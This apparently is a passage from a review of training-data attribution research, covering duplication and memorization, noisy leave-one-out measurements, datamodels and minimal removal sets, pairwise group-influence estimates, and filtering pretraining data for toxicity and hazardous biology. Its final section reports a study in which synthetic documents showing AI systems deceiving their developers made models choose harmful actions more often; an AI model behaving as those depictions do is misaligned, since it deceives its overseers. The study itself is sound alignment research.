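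Similar documents also do not divide a fixed amount of influence among themselves. In the same example, the scores of two copies sum to 1.5, those of ten copies to 0.75, and those of twenty to about 0.08. The total is too high when there are few copies and approaches zero as the number of copies grows.

### Copies make a text easier to extract

Many studies of memorization instead measure whether a model can be made to reproduce a training text. Duplication has the opposite effect on that measure. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a finding that models trained on a dataset generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on the same dataset with repeated passages and near-duplicates removed.

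Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both effects in the same models. They further trained GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, on question-and-answer records. One thousand records were unique. Another hundred came in five versions each: the original, and four copies in which a random token replaced one token of the answer. They trained 1,000 models, and each of the 1,500 records had an even chance of being in each model's training set. They measured self-influence as how much a model's loss on a record fell when the training set included that record. To measure extraction, they gave each model the question and scored its answer against the true one with BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

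The records with near-duplicates had lower average self-influence than the unique records (0.495 versus 1.410) but higher average BLEU (0.363 versus 0.070). They seemed to matter less individually, but were on average about five times as easy to extract, as measured by BLEU.

These results are compatible, as the bread example with diminishing returns suggests. A model learns a text better when the corpus contains more versions of it, which makes the text easier to extract, but each version adds less.

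The measured drop also shows that near-duplicates are imperfect substitutes. If any one of the five versions had been enough, a record's self-influence would have fallen to about 6% of the value for a unique record, but it fell only to 35%. The altered tokens may have prevented one version from fully replacing another, or each further version may have kept lowering the loss. Both explanations seem likely, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

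Meeus and colleagues recommend measuring every training record's influence on a text, not only the text's influence on itself. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates, so a low ratio suggests that other records contain the same content. They found the same pattern in 20,000 labelled photographs, where one picture's influence on itself was 0.6680 and a near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. The ratio works well with five versions of a text, but with a hundred, each influence could be so small that the ratio would mostly reflect noise.

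### Tiny effects and noisy measurements

Readers need the uncertainty around a near-zero score to tell whether the document has almost no effect or the experiment had too few runs to detect its effect.

Suppose that accuracy on a validation article varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between an average over 100 models and an average over 300 would then have a standard error of about 0.0023. Someone who already suspected one training article could be fairly confident of an influence of 0.005. But someone searching two million articles for the source would be looking at the largest of two million chance differences, typically about five standard errors, or 0.012. So finding an unknown source takes a considerably larger effect than confirming a suspected one. Zhang and colleagues saw no noticeable relationship between the documents in pairs with an influence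 below 0.02, apparently because of noise.

Earlier researchers had reported that influence functions can't predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete, then retrained it with single examples missing. They predicted the effect of each removal with unrolled differentiation, which calculates how a change in an example's weight would carry through every step of training. Over individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero. It rose as they averaged over more random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) and approached 0.9 with several hundred, which shows that the removals did have an effect, though a very small one.

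Averages can also miss effects, as in the regression problem, where removing one point mainly made the predictions more uncertain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare whole distributions of outcomes, which they call distributional training data attribution. They ranked random subsets of training data by how much removing each one changed the average outcome, and again by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for a set of handwritten digits, about as many as two unrelated rankings would share. Zhang and colleagues' scores are differences between averages, so a document could score zero and still make the outcome of training more or less predictable.

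The 2,550-run experiment in *LoRIF* is a direct test for language models. *LoRIF* randomly chose 50 sequences to remove from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 seeds, it trained GPT-2 small once on the full set and 50 more times, each time without one of the chosen sequences. Runs with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order. Removing a sequence shortened its batch of eight and left the other batches unchanged. *LoRIF* then measured the change in loss on 487 validation texts.

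Pairing runs this way can save a lot of computation. If sharing a seed gave the paired runs a correlation of 0.99, about 200 pairs would replace the 40,000 independent runs in the bread example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the effects with independent seeds, so pairing isn't essential, but without it most experiments on language models would probably require too much computation.

For each validation text, *LoRIF* ranked the 50 sequences by measured effect and by the effect its method predicted. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.397, compared with 0.365 for an older method. Noise would have given an average near zero, so removing one training sequence evidently has a systematic effect on a language model. The result has limits, though. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of validation texts but not for the choice of the 50 sequences. The correlations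 measure only how well the method predicted the order of the effects, not their size. Each sequence was about a thousandth of the training data, whereas a document in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was about one part in 500,000 of a model's training set.

A second experiment in *LoRIF* used a much larger corpus of 232,585 sequences and removed sequences in groups. For each of ten validation texts, the experimenters deleted the 128 sequences that their method ranked as most helpful, about 0.06% of the corpus, and retrained the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 0.87 on average. Deleting the top 1% raised it by 2.87. They did not retrain without each of the 128 sequences separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the group's effect differs from the sum of the individual effects.

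### Small models and sixty passes

Zhang and colleagues trained each model for 60 epochs, or passes through its data, because they had cut the corpora down and wanted the models to fit the data closely enough for memorization to be visible. On average, accuracy on validation text began to fall after about five epochs, while memorization kept growing. On RealNews, the memorization scores of 59% of the articles rose at every stage the researchers examined.

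The influence of 0.378 is for a model that had processed the same article 60 times. Developers usually train large models on massive corpora for far fewer passes, and a single pass would probably produce a much smaller influence. Larger corpora also tend to contain more restatements of any common idea, which should further reduce the influence of each document.

But model size has the opposite effect. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, larger language models memorize more of their training data and memorize it faster. A present-day model might need only one or two documents to learn a rare fact that a model with 112 million parameters would have needed dozens of passes to learn. Single documents could therefore matter more for rare facts in large models than these experiments suggest, and less for common ideas. The 2021 results don't show how the two tendencies balance.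 Repeating the experiment at full scale would require 400 training runs on a quarter of the corpus each, or about as much compute as training the final model a hundred times.

The most serious gap in these results is influence between texts that share an idea but not its wording. When a training article strongly influenced these small models' predictions of another text, the two usually had a lot of text in common. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would also show strong influence between documents that share only meaning. They suggest testing this with versions of the same Wikipedia article from different dates, which may express the same information in different words. The measurement function would probably have to change too, because accuracy on exact tokens counts the right idea in other words as an error.

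## Removing groups of examples from classifiers

The experiments on language models mostly scored documents one at a time. Studying groups of examples takes less compute with classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. A small classifier trains in seconds, and because it gives a definite answer, researchers can ask how many training examples they would have to remove to change it.

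### A formula fitted to 300,000 classifiers

In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as ships and dogs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the training images. Each classifier took about 17 seconds to train on one chip. For each test photograph, they recorded the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other. A positive margin means the classifier is right.

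They then looked for a simple formula that would predict the margin from the list of images in the training subset. Let sⱼ be 1 if image j is in the subset and 0 if it is not. The formula, which they call a datamodel, is

predicted margin = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀₀s₅₀₀₀₀.

Each weight wⱼ is the amount that image j adds to the margin for this one test photograph. Ilyas and colleagues chose the weights that minimized the sum of the squared errors and a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty sets most of the unhelpful weights to exactly zero. They used the same 300,000 classifiers for every test photograph and repeated only the fitting.

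On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 classifiers trained on each half. This is surprising because the formula can't represent redundancy, since an image adds the same amount whether or not its duplicates are present. Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have "very little justification" for expecting a sum to work so well. One likely reason is that random halves of 50,000 images resemble each other. A half almost never lacks every member of a large group of similar images, so these halves rarely show what happens when the whole group is gone. Using margins probably helps too, because a margin can keep rising as evidence accumulates, whereas v in the bread examples could not exceed 1.

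A harder test is to remove a chosen group from the full training set. The formula predicts that the margin will fall by the sum of the group's weights. Ilyas and colleagues removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a dataset of satellite images.

They also removed up to 2,560 images chosen at random from all those with zero weight, and the margin hardly moved. This is some evidence that the formula does not overlook large joint effects, but a random selection would seldom include every member of a group of duplicates.

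The weights depend on the size of the subsets, as do the scores from random quarters of a news corpus. Smaller subsets more often leave out most of a group of similar images, and the formula then divides the group's effect among its members. In some cases, weights fitted to random tenths of the data picked out near-duplicates of a test photograph that weights fitted to halves had missed. Small subsets work less well for an unusual photograph whose classification depends on two or three training images, because they leave out so much that the formula can't separate the effects of individual missing images. Classifiers trained on smaller subsets are also less accurate. Accuracy fell from 93% with all the data to 90% with half and 72% with a tenth, so weights fitted to tenths describe a rather different model from the one trained on all the data.

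These weights are closely related to the credit rules in the bread examples. Ilyas and colleagues prove that if a similar formula for accuracy is fitted without the penalty and on enough random halves, it recovers the difference in accuracy between classifiers trained with and without an image, up to a rescaling. That difference is very nearly the image's Banzhaf value.

### The fewest images whose removal changes the answer

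Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a test photograph as the smallest set of training images such that classifiers trained without it misclassify the photograph on average. "On average" means that the mean margin is below zero, so more than half of the classifiers could still be right if the others were badly wrong. Data support is the classifier equivalent of the smallest removal set for an idea.

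There are too many possible sets to test them all. But the formula predicts a group's effect by adding up its images' weights, so the most damaging group of k images should be the k images with the largest weights. For each of 300 randomly chosen test photographs, Ilyas and colleagues removed the top 10 images, then the top 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 1,280. They trained 20 classifiers without each group, averaged their margins, and interpolated to estimate the group size at which the average margin reached zero.

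Retraining showed that these first estimates were often slightly too small. When the researchers removed exactly the estimated number of images, the classifiers misclassified only 67% of the 300 photographs. Removing 20% more images raised the figure to 92%, so they adopted the larger numbers. An interpolated size of 100, for example, became a reported support of 120. Retraining therefore confirmed that removing a set of the reported size is enough to cause misclassification for 92% of the photographs, while the reported size for the rest is an unconfirmed estimate.

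About a fifth of the photographs had an estimated support of fewer than 40 images, and over a quarter had fewer than 100. For about half, the estimate is 250 images or fewer in the main analysis but fewer than 200 in the introduction. The accompanying figure of 0.4% of the training set is 200 images. Since 200 images are only 4% of the 5,000 training images in one category, many correct answers depend on a small, specific part of the data.

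If the smallest set of training images whose removal pushes a photograph's average margin below zero really has 200 members, no single image is the source of the classifier's answer, since deleting any 199 images would not be enough. The answer still depends on identifiable data, because Ilyas and colleagues could name a group of images and show that the classifier fails without it.

Mislabeling training images changes a classifier's predictions much more than deleting them does. For half of the test photographs, giving 35 chosen training images the same wrong label was enough to change the prediction. Unlike deletion, a wrong label adds evidence for another answer, so 35 does not measure how many images the original answer relied on.

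### Flipping a text classifier

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for sets of training examples whose removal would change a text classifier's prediction. They wanted to let people contest automated decisions. For example, a student who receives a poor grade from a grading program might be able to show that the grade depends on a few badly labelled essays.

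The experiments used logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of a text and converts the total to a probability. One version used word counts as features, and another used numerical summaries from BERT, an early language model. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions agree well with retraining for this kind of classifier.

Their basic method uses an influence function to estimate how much removing each training text would change the predicted probability. It ranks the texts by this estimate, then adds up the estimates from the top until the total is large enough to flip the prediction. An improved version updates the classifier's parameters as if those texts had been removed, recalculates the influences, and looks for a smaller set within the first. It repeats this until it can find no smaller set, which takes 2.3 passes on average. For essays with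 BERT features, this reduced the average set from 484 texts to 135. The table gives the results of the improved version. The last two columns are percentages of all test texts.

| Task | Features | Average size of the sets found | Search found a set | Retraining flipped the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Word counts | 151 | 78% | 78% |
| Movie reviews | BERT | 303 | 79% | 72% |
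| Essays | Word counts | 134 | 12% | 11% |
| Essays | BERT | 135 | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions | Word counts | 345 | 91% | 91% |
| Emotions | BERT | 327 | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech | Word counts | 415 | 67% | 60% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 239 | 53% | 44% |
| Tweets | Word counts | 177 | 99% | 91% |
| Tweets | BERT | 569 | 90% | 68% |

Yang and colleagues say that retraining almost always confirms the sets their search finds. That is true for movie reviews with word counts, but about a quarter of the sets failed this check for tweets with BERT features.

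Removing every training essay with the predicted label would leave only essays with the other label, and the classifier would almost certainly predict that label instead. A flipping set therefore exists for practically every test text, and an unsuccessful search shows only that this method could not find one. So the low figures for essays do not mean that most grades would survive any deletion.

Some predictions depended on a single training text. For example, the classifier wrongly judged a favourable review to be negative, and removing one negative review from the training data corrected the error. Both reviews mention sex and drugs but have little else in common. Leave-one-out influence would have identified this source without a search for groups. Yang and colleagues also found that deleting a fairly small number of examples would overturn some high-confidence predictions, so a model's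 confidence in an answer is an unreliable guide to how many examples support it.

### Why a found set is only an upper bound

Retraining without 40 images and seeing the prediction change proves that removing 40 is enough. Proving that 40 is the smallest number requires showing that removing any set of 39 or fewer leaves the prediction unchanged. CIFAR-10's training set contains about 1.25 billion pairs of images, and testing the pairs alone, with one 17-second retraining run for each, would take over 600 years on one chip.

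The size of the set a search finds also depends on how the search ranks the images. Ilyas and colleagues ran the same search with rankings from other methods, including influence functions and similarity between images. With the best of these rankings, the search had to remove over 600 images per photograph to make the classifier fail on 20% of the photographs, compared with 40 with the datamodel ranking. The sets found with the datamodel ranking could also be much larger than the true minimum.

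Redundancy is one reason a search may overestimate how many training images must be removed to change a classifier's prediction. Suppose the margin for a photograph is the sum of 3 if at least one of five near-duplicates is in the training set, 0.2 for each of ten other images, and a constant −2.5. With all the data, the margin is 3 + 2 − 2.5 = 2.5. Removing the five duplicates lowers it to −0.5, and no smaller set would make it negative. But in random halves of the data, a duplicate changes the margin only when the other four are absent, so its weight is 3/16 = 0.1875. A search that ranks images by weight will therefore remove the ten others first, at 0.2 each. The margin stays positive until the last duplicate is also removed, so the search returns fifteen images, although removing the five duplicates would be enough.

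Ten of those fifteen images did not need to be removed, so an image's presence in a found set does not prove that it mattered to the answer. In the smallest possible set, every image matters, because putting any one back would restore the correct answer. The 20% that Ilyas and colleagues add to their estimates makes removing a set more likely to change the answer, but also makes the set more likely to include unnecessary images.

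The smallest set of training examples whose removal flips a prediction may not be unique. If the 40th and 41st images in a ranking have almost the same weight, swapping them will often give another set of 40 that also flips the prediction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several distinct sets may each do so. One set may be enough for somebody contesting a grade, but finding it doesn't establish that it is the only possible source of the prediction.

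### Estimating group effects without retraining

Retraining most large models for every group of interest takes too much compute. The alternative that needs the least compute is to estimate the influence of each example in a group and add up the estimates. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this approach in 2019, mostly on linear classifiers. According to Ley and colleagues, the estimated and actual effects of large groups correlated surprisingly strongly. But estimates that are consistently far too small can still correlate strongly with the actual effects.

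Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples. Let N be the number of training examples and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on example i at the trained parameters. Let H be the Hessian of the training loss, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Removing example i shifts the parameters by roughly uᵢ/N, where uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ. For a group S, the shifts add up to

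δ ≈ (1/N) Σ uᵢ,

where the sum runs over the members of S. Let f be the loss on test data, so that a rise in f means worse predictions. Summed influence follows the slope of f in a straight line:

change in f ≈ ∇f · δ.

This is a sum of separate contributions, one for each example. Heo and colleagues also take account of the curvature of f, given by its own Hessian H_f:

change in f ≈ ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀH_f δ.

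Because δ is a sum over examples, multiplying out the second term gives one product for every pair:

½ δᵀH_f δ ≈ (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(i, j), where κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ.

The double sum also pairs each example with itself, and that term corrects the estimate for removing that example alone. Each pair of different examples a and b appears twice, as (a, b) and (b, a), so the two terms together contribute κ(a, b)/N².

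Suppose that a model has one parameter, that the loss f has a slope of 0.4 and a curvature of 2, and that removing either of two identical examples shifts the parameter by 0.1. Removing one raises the loss by 0.4 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.05. Removing both shifts the parameter by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12. This is 0.02 more than twice the effect of removing one, and the extra 0.02 is the pair's term. Adding examples instead changes the sign of only the slope term, so adding one copy lowers the loss by 0.03, but adding two lowers it by only 0.04. Summing individual effects therefore underestimates the damage from removing duplicates and overestimates the benefit of adding them.

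For logistic regression with two categories, Heo and colleagues work out the sign of the pair's term exactly. Let xᵢ be the features of example i, yᵢ its label (0 or 1), and pᵢ the probability that the classifier gives to label 1. The gradient is (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, and substituting it into κ gives

κ(a, b) = (pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b) × ⟨xₐ, x_b⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for a measure of similarity that takes both Hessians into account. The difference p − y is negative for an example with label 1 and positive for one with label 0. If two similar examples have the same label, their product is positive, which means that they are redundant. With different labels the product is negative, and the two examples are complementary. A photograph of a trainer and a very similar photograph of an ankle boot show a classifier where one category ends and the other begins, so adding both helps by more than the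 sum of their separate effects. Heo and colleagues extend the result to deep classifiers under some further assumptions, and found the same pattern in three image datasets. The pairs of categories with the lowest average κ looked alike but had different labels, while the highest averages came from pairs within one category.

An earlier correction by Basu, You and Feizi (2020) also uses second derivatives, but it takes them of the parameters with respect to the examples' weights, rather than of f with respect to the parameters. Heo and colleagues argue that a neural network's parameters may not change smoothly as examples lose weight, so the curvature of that change is an unstable basis for an estimate. They say that Basu and colleagues also reported worse results on non-linear models.

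### Testing the pairwise term

Heo and colleagues compared these estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. Four classify images, and two predict numbers, such as the strength of concrete. The models range from logistic regression to a small version of the networks used for photographs. For each combination, they deliberately chose 50 difficult groups, each made up of a random example and the 399 others for which the model's outputs were most similar (99 others for the small concrete dataset). They retrained the model without each group and ranked the groups by the change in test loss.

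The estimate with the pairwise term had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, exceeding that of summed influence by up to 0.67. The correlation for summed influence ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on the harder combinations. The correction from Basu and colleagues gave unstable results, and adding it to the pairwise term either made little difference or made the estimates considerably worse. The pairwise term therefore helps to rank groups of similar examples correctly, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the estimated effects have the right size.

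When an idea has a hundred sources, the size of the removed group matters. In the bread example with diminishing returns, one can treat v as a smooth function of the number of documents and use its slope and curvature at one hundred to estimate the effect of removing some of them.

| Documents removed, out of 100 | Slope only | Slope and curvature | Actual fall in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.0040 |
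| 50 | 0.0152 | 0.0347 | 0.0710 |
| 100 | 0.0304 | 0.1083 | 0.9941 |

Curvature makes the estimate nearly exact for ten documents, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the effect of removing all hundred. Any estimate based only on models close to the trained one is likely to have this weakness, because a model that never learned the idea may be far from one that did. The formula for κ is another reason to expect this weakness. When a classifier already predicts its training examples almost perfectly, the differences p − y are tiny, so the pairwise terms are too.

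The method is easier to defend for choosing data than for tracing it. Heo and colleagues used it to select 13,534 training examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They selected examples one at a time and penalised each candidate for its overlap with those already chosen. The model trained on their selection scored best on five of seven tests of reasoning and reading. The exceptions were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ECQA, which tests common sense. Its average score was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for taking the examples with the highest individual influence.

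That last method used the same gradients without the pairwise term, and it did worse than random selection on six of the seven tests, probably because its highest-scoring examples were redundant with one another. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Heo and colleagues found that selecting a few hundred examples by individual influence gave a set made up mostly of a few digits. However, these tests measure how useful the chosen data is and don't compare estimated and actual group effects in a language model.

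### Different groups, different scores

In the work described so far, either a person supplied the group or a search constructed it. Ley and colleagues make the choice of groups an explicit part of attribution. In their framework, the user divides the training data into k non-overlapping groups, then scores each group by the effect of leaving it out. This takes k + 1 models, instead of the n + 1 needed to leave out each of n examples separately. Their main aim is speed, and they report attribution 10 to 50 times faster, with some loss of accuracy that the user can control through group size. They suggest grouping similar examples, since these affect a model in similar ways.

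How the examples are grouped affects the scores even when every retraining result is exact. Suppose that images A and A′ are duplicates, that either is enough for a correct classification, and that images B and B′ are irrelevant to it. If the groups are {A, A′} and {B, B′}, the first scores 1 and the second 0. If they are {A, B} and {A′, B′}, both score 0, because removing either group leaves a copy of the useful image in the other. Summing the influence of individual images hides this problem, because each image has the same score in any group and regrouping only changes which scores are added together.

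Grouping examples by similarity does not always produce separate groups. Text A may be a near-duplicate of B, and B of C, while A and C differ too much to meet the similarity threshold. Someone then has to decide whether the three form one group or where to split them. Paraphrases make this harder, because one text can restate material from several others.

Another approach is to score texts individually and use groups only to refine the scores. *SCARV* (2026) tests this for rankings of training texts, which developers use to find mislabelled examples or decide what to keep. Near-identical texts can change places in these rankings when only the random seed changes. Most of the paper's experiments use logistic regression classifiers with word-based features. With near-duplicates added to a dataset of film reviews, rankings by the classifier's loss on each text had an average correlation of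 0.60 between seeds. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the correlation was only 0.33. Rankings by a gradient-based influence score were much steadier, at 0.96 and 0.88. All four figures cover whole datasets, not just the redundant texts, so they don't show how much of the instability comes from redundancy.

*SCARV* then takes each text's median score over five seeds. This raises the two loss-based correlations to 0.84 and 0.63. Adding a step that pulls the scores of similar texts towards a shared group value gives 0.80 and 0.64, so grouping makes little difference here and slightly reduces stability for the film reviews. Grouping helps more when there are few seeds to combine or when the groups reflect real repetition in the data.

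A more stable ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. *SCARV* reports that in small comparisons, stabilising the scores sometimes improved their agreement with leave-one-out influence and sometimes reduced it. Exact copies have the same expected influence, so any order between them is arbitrary. Reporting one score for a group of copies would be more informative than a stable ranking of its members.

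### What a fixed grouping settles

Scoring groups instead of single documents may seem only to move the problem, since it is still necessary to identify which group an idea came from. A group can also score zero because another group contains copies of its examples. The same difficulty affects payments to companies that supply data, when each company's data is treated as a group.

However, a group's score has a definite meaning if the groups are defined by something that does not depend on the results, such as who published each text. An experiment can then test whether the model changes when one publisher's texts are removed. The effect is often much easier to measure than a single document's influence because it is larger, as in the bread example.

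Comparing influence scores for single texts and whole publishers can help locate redundancy. If each text from a publisher has almost no influence but removing them all makes a clear difference, the texts are redundant with each other but not with the rest of the data. If removing them all makes no difference, the model may have learned the same content from other sources, or it may have learned nothing from these texts that affects the measurement. Removing two or more publishers together can distinguish these cases.

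With few enough groups, an experimenter can test every combination. Ten groups have 1,024 subsets. At an average of 17 seconds per run, one chip could train a CIFAR-10 classifier on every subset in about five hours, or 20 times on each in about four days. The experimenter could then identify every smallest removal set made up of whole groups, up to the remaining noise, whereas a search gives only an upper bound on the size of such a set. The experimenter could also calculate exact Shapley values for the groups. These results would not show how to divide credit among the examples within a group, and a different grouping would need a new experiment.

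For an idea, the most informative group to remove is all the documents that convey it, but deciding which documents belong in that group is much harder than grouping documents by publisher.

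## Removing a whole topic from pretraining data

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a large general corpus. Developers can measure how much an idea in a model depends on the documents that convey it by filtering out those documents, training a new model on the rest, and comparing it with a model trained on everything. This takes two training runs, regardless of how many documents are filtered out.

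### Choosing documents by influence

One way to choose what to remove is to estimate each document's influence and remove the documents with the highest scores. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried this with toxic language, such as insults and threats, in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. They then collected prompts with toxic continuations and used an influence function to estimate how much each training example raised the average log-probability of those continuations. They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of examples and retrained the model from scratch each time.

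To measure toxicity, they generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and used a classifier to score each continuation from 0 to 1. Their main metric, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts.

Removing up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered toxicity by 33%, but it also raised perplexity by 21% and reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%.

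One explanation is that toxic language was redundant in the web text, so the remaining half may still have contained plenty of it. Similarly, half of the bread documents were nearly enough to teach the idea.

But the influence scores also selected the wrong examples. In another experiment, Coalson and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to find toxic examples and replaced them with clean text. Expected maximum toxicity fell 39%, from 0.557 to 0.339, and perplexity improved slightly. Filtering by content therefore reduced toxicity more than removing half the corpus by influence did. The comparison somewhat favours the content filter, because the same classifier also scored the continuations. Some of the loss of fluency in the first experiment may also have come from training on less text.

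### Choosing tokens instead

Coalson and colleagues give two reasons why the influence scores worked badly. High-scoring examples often contain many tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation or "the". Each score also covers a whole 2,048-token example, even if only one sentence of it is abusive.

They addressed both problems by scoring each token and subtracting its influence on harmless text. Let g_tox be the average gradient of the log-probability of toxic continuations, g_safe the same for harmless continuations, H the Hessian of the training loss, and Lᵢⱼ the loss on token j of example i. The token's score is

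sᵢⱼ = −(g_tox − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢⱼ.

The loss on an example is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the token scores add up to the example's score. Suppose 48 abusive tokens score 0.3 each and the other 2,000 tokens score −0.01 each. The example's total is 14.4 − 20 = −5.6, so it would look harmless in a ranking of whole examples, but the abusive tokens would show up in a ranking of tokens.

Taking the tokens with the highest scores did not work well either, because some were stray tokens in irrelevant text. Coalson and colleagues therefore kept only tokens in the top 1% of scores and ranked the examples by how many of these tokens they contained and how high the tokens scored. They worked down this ranking, selecting the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, until they had 2% of the corpus.

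Their full method penalises the model for assigning high probability to the selected tokens, which is a stronger intervention than removal. A test with the larger Pythia-410M separates the two effects. Training that only ignored the selected tokens lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.57 to 0.30, compared with 0.36 for the content filter, and left perplexity unchanged. Penalising the tokens lowered it to 0.14 and raised perplexity by about 5%. Ignoring a token is not quite the same as deleting it, because the model still uses it as context for later tokens.

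Ignoring 2% of the tokens nearly halved toxicity in one model, whereas removing half of the examples reduced it by only a third in a smaller one. A whole document can be too large a unit for attribution, or too small when many documents repeat an idea. Matlin and colleagues point out that the tests on larger models reused the same selected tokens from the same corpus, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for other text.

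### Removing a hazardous topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed factual knowledge rather than a manner of writing such as toxicity. The knowledge came from areas of biology that have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material.

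The simpler filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. A two-step filter ran a classifier on these documents and kept the ones classified as off topic. This filter removed 4.96% of documents in the final stage.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions related to the topic. One version listed the four answers in the prompt. The other left them out, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer. Guessing would score 25% on both versions. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

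| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Answers listed | Answers not listed | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Two-step | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-step | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the questions had no listed answers, all four filtered models scored at about the level of guessing. This is good evidence that the unfiltered model learned the tested facts from documents in the removed group. The general scores hardly fell. Most of the apparent improvement in the third row comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering helps.

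On multiple-choice questions, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain. The filtered models may also have used general biology to rule out wrong answers, or learned some of the material from documents that the filter missed. Whether filtering seems to have removed all of the knowledge or only half therefore depends on how the knowledge is measured.

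O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on unrelated encyclopedia text, and the models' scores did not change. Similar training quickly restored the knowledge in models where the researchers had instead suppressed it after pretraining. The filtered models thus seem never to have learned the material, whereas the other models still had it in some form. The filtered models could still answer questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed stored facts but not the ability to use facts supplied in the prompt.

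*Deep Ignorance* and *IF-GUIDE*'s content filter both replace the text they remove with other text to keep the amount of training constant. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) also holds the number of training steps fixed, because if removing a dataset shortened training, large datasets would look more influential simply for being large. Strictly, this approach measures the effect of replacing a topic with more of everything else, which is usually closer to what people want to know than the effect of training on less data.

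### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether models learn how an AI system behaves from what people write about AI. Their unfiltered model started from the same pretrained model that O'Brien and colleagues used as a baseline. For the filtered model, they used keyword lists to remove general discussion of AI and negative depictions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.30% of the main corpus and 7.88% of the final-stage data, and they replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining text.

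The researchers trained two more models, each on the unfiltered corpus plus a different set of synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the data. One set depicted AI systems that chose harmful actions, such as deceiving their developers, and the other depicted systems that considered such actions and rejected them. The researchers gave each model short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model chose the harmful action. Choosing at random would give 50%. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks.

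| Training data | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the topic lowered the rate by 14 to 18 percentage points, so ordinary writing about AI made harmful choices more likely on balance. The removed text surely included favourable depictions as well as hostile ones, and the measured effect is the net result of both. Matlin and colleagues warn that broad groups can hide opposing effects. In the second experiment, adding only good examples had a far larger effect than removing the whole topic.

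The effect of removing this text also depended on what else was in the corpus. Tice and colleagues report that a model with both the filter and the good examples performed about as well as one with the good examples alone. Natural text about AI therefore made a difference of 14 points in the original corpus and very little in the enriched one. This is partly because a rate of 9% leaves little room for improvement, but we would also expect it if the two interventions substitute for each other. Redundancy can thus hide the influence of a whole topic as well as that of a single document.

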